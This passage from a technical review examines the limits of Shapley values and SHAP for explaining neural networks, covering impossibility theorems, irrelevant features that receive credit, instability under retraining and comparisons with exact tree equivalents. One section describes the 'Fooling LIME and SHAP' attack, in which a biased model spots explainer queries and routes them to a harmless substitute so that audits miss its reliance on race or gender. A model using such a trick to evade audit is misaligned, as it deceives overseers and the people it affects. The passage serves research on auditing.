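People can easily misread a positive Shapley value as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature and the score 2 − (*x* − 1)². If *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average score is 0. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. But the score is highest at *x* = 1, so either increasing or decreasing *x* would lower it.

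They also show that Shapley values can hide large differences between features. If a model multiplies independent features with means of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

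*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the counterexamples to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

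The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature changes slightly. For any local behaviour, such as rising or falling, and for any number φ, there is a model that behaves that way near the input and gives the feature the value φ. The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Its Shapley value is *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f*, so raising *f* far away from *x* lowers the value without changing anything near *x*. In the worst case, then, a test based only on the Shapley value satisfies

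sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour when it is present and specificity the rate at which it correctly reports its absence. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. The result requires a baseline with some weight outside the small range in question, and a class of models flexible enough to contain the counterexamples. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

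A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight data sets, including Fashion-MNIST. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether each method's values predicted which way the output would change and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, including the gradient, which is reliable only for changes much smaller than these.

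The image test was somewhat unfair to SHAP, because it changed single pixels and the software hides groups of them. The tree would also fail the theorem's standard, because a flexible enough network could agree with the tree on all 70,000 Fashion-MNIST images and behave in almost any way on inputs between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the network. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit change in a feature, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by more than 0.01. By their formula, *n* random queries detect such a feature with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries give at least 92%. For ten pixels at once, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The masks and the edited bag in the work on hybrid trees are also direct queries, but there are far fewer of them.

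### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva object even to exactly computed Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They prove that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

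Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) illustrate this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a small tree. Both features are 0 or 1. If *x*₁ = 1, the output is 1. If *x*₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when *x*₂ = 0 and 1.5 when *x*₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing *x*₁ guarantees the output and *x*₂ makes no difference. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

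| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| *x*₁ | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature *x*₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature *x*₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. Following the tree one step shows that the prediction depends on *x*₁, but anyone who reads the Shapley values as measures of dependence will pick *x*₂.

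*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example of this problem in which the output changes too smoothly for sudden jumps to be the cause.

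The Shapley value of 0.25 correctly answers a different question, about how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. If *x*₁ is unknown, learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The critics do not reject Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of payoff, and the proposed repair is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, *x*₁ then gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0.

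Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with SHAP's on 11 data sets. They measured the overlap between the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits, the average was close to zero, and the overlap never exceeded 0.06 in the 20 images they tried. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. The low overlap for images does not by itself show that SHAP is wrong, because two reasonable methods could also choose different top five pixels from among hundreds.

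The repair does not solve the problem of the two equal activations. Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is too hard for most networks, so the software checks it only on a sample. If the sample contains only real pictures, fixing *z*₂ appears to guarantee "sneaker" just as fixing *z*₁ does, and each gets half the credit in both the network and the tree. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that the repaired scores are equal for any two trees that compute the same function. A hybrid's tree and M agree only approximately, and only on the data, so this result does not show that the tree's scores apply to M.

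### Manipulated explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a working version of the attack mentioned earlier, in which a biased model passes artificial queries to a harmless substitute:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, and ψ(*x*) otherwise.

Here *f* is the biased model and ψ the substitute. A random forest, trained on real examples and altered copies of them, distinguishes real inputs from artificial ones. LIME and SHAP query the classifier mostly with artificial inputs, which it passes to ψ, so their explanations mostly describe ψ.

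Slack and colleagues tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. In each case *f*'s predictions depended only on race or gender. They report that the explanations did not identify the sensitive feature as important for any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

A surrogate tree trained on real cases is less vulnerable to this attack, because the biased part of the model supplies all its training labels. But a dishonest company can choose the surrogate itself, which is the weakness Aïvodji and colleagues exploited. The masking experiments are more vulnerable than the tree, because masked activations are also unlike real ones and a doctored M could respond to them differently. For an honestly trained network, the attack matters mainly as an extreme case of a general weakness, that SHAP's values can depend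 heavily on inputs the network will never receive.

### Rankings that change with retraining

A bank that retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed may find that SHAP now ranks debt above income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such changes in ranking are unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Retraining can produce two good models, one relying more on income and the other more on debt. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves income and debt unranked. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

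They address this by averaging the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. The average suits someone who wants to know which features help predict loan defaults. It is less helpful to an applicant whom one particular model rejected, because most of the average comes from models that never assessed the application.

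Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly describes each model, so it is not at fault here. Surrogate trees are worse in this respect, because they vary even when the network they describe stays the same.

### RENTT's exact importances

One way to judge SHAP is to compare it with an exact description of the same network. Monke and colleagues use RENTT's trees to find the linear formula that a ReLU network applies to each input, and they derive two measures of feature importance from it. A feature's effect is its weight in the formula, and its contribution is that weight times the feature's value.

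They first trained small networks on two functions for which the right answer is known, |*x*| and 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.001*x*₃. In their detailed results, SHAP matched RENTT on both functions apart from a constant offset, although their abstract says that only RENTT gave the expected results. For |*x*|, the offset arises because RENTT measures from 0 and SHAP from the average output of 0.5. At *x* = −0.8, RENTT's contribution is therefore 0.8 and SHAP's is 0.3, and adding each to its baseline gives the output of 0.8. LIME did worse on |*x*|, where its values formed plateaus that depended on its settings.

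On real data the methods differed much more. The typical difference between RENTT and the other local methods was at least 150% of the average size of the values, and for classification it ranged from about 1,700% to 10,400%. Some of this difference is probably due to scale, because RENTT's formula gives the output before any final non-linear function.

Monke and colleagues also applied SHAP and LIME to both the network and its equivalent tree. On classification tasks, the values for the two models differed by 14% to 277%, even though the models gave the same predictions. Exact Shapley values would be the same for both, so the differences must come from estimation or from how the software handled the two models. These differences are a good reason to repeat a SHAP calculation before relying on it.

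Monke and colleagues rightly caution that "importance" has several meanings, and that a comparison with their own measure may favour their interpretation. For a ReLU network, RENTT's effect is the gradient and its contribution is gradient × input, two of the saliency methods described earlier. RENTT computes both exactly, but that does not make either the one true measure of importance.

### Combinations and conditions

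Suppose two networks each have two activations that are either on (1) or off (0), and both activations are on for a certain picture. The first network outputs "sneaker" only if both are on, and the second outputs "sneaker" if at least one is on. If absent activations are set to zero, the Shapley values for this picture are 0.5 and 0.5 in both networks, so a reader cannot tell from them whether switching off one activation would change the output. A tree with a single oblique split can show the difference, because the split is *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≥ 1.5 for the first network and *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≥ 0.5 for the second.

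Making the tree sparse can remove this advantage. In the earlier example with 200 images, the network used the second rule, but a moderate penalty produced a tree that tested only one activation. Shapley values computed from the network would have given credit to both activations.

The two approaches are closely related. With zero as the replacement, *v*(*S*) is M's output with the activations in *S* kept and the rest set to zero. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's masks do exactly this. Each of their experiments measures the payoff of one set of activations, such as the 20 at one node, while a Shapley value averages over the payoffs of all possible sets.

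This makes a direct comparison easy. For the pictures that reach the node separating sneakers from bags, one could estimate the Shapley values of all 400 activations for M's "sneaker" score minus its "bag" score, and select the 32 activations whose values have the largest average size. One could then compare masks that keep or remove these 32 with masks based on the tree's 32 and on random sets. If the tree's set controlled M's answers no better than the Shapley set, there would be no special reason to think the tree had found the responsible neurons.

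Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report no such comparison with their experiments on LeNet-5, and they cite no evidence about Shapley values when they draw the contrast. In their masking experiments, Hada and colleagues compared the sparse tree with a linear classifier and a CART tree.

An exact Shapley value is true of the original network, given the chosen replacement for missing features, so there is no need to argue that it carries over from a surrogate. A SHAP estimate adds sampling error, which more queries can reduce. The tree's guarantee covers only the hybrid of network and tree, so the contrast is wrong about guarantees. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán did test their findings on the original network, which many users of SHAP never do, but SHAP users could run such tests too.

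The contrast is fairer when applied to the questions each tool helps people ask. A Shapley value of 0.3 for one activation in one picture makes no definite prediction about what would happen if that activation changed. A node in the tree implies that certain activations should decide between sneakers and bags in every picture that reaches it, and an experiment that changes those activations in M can show that this is false.
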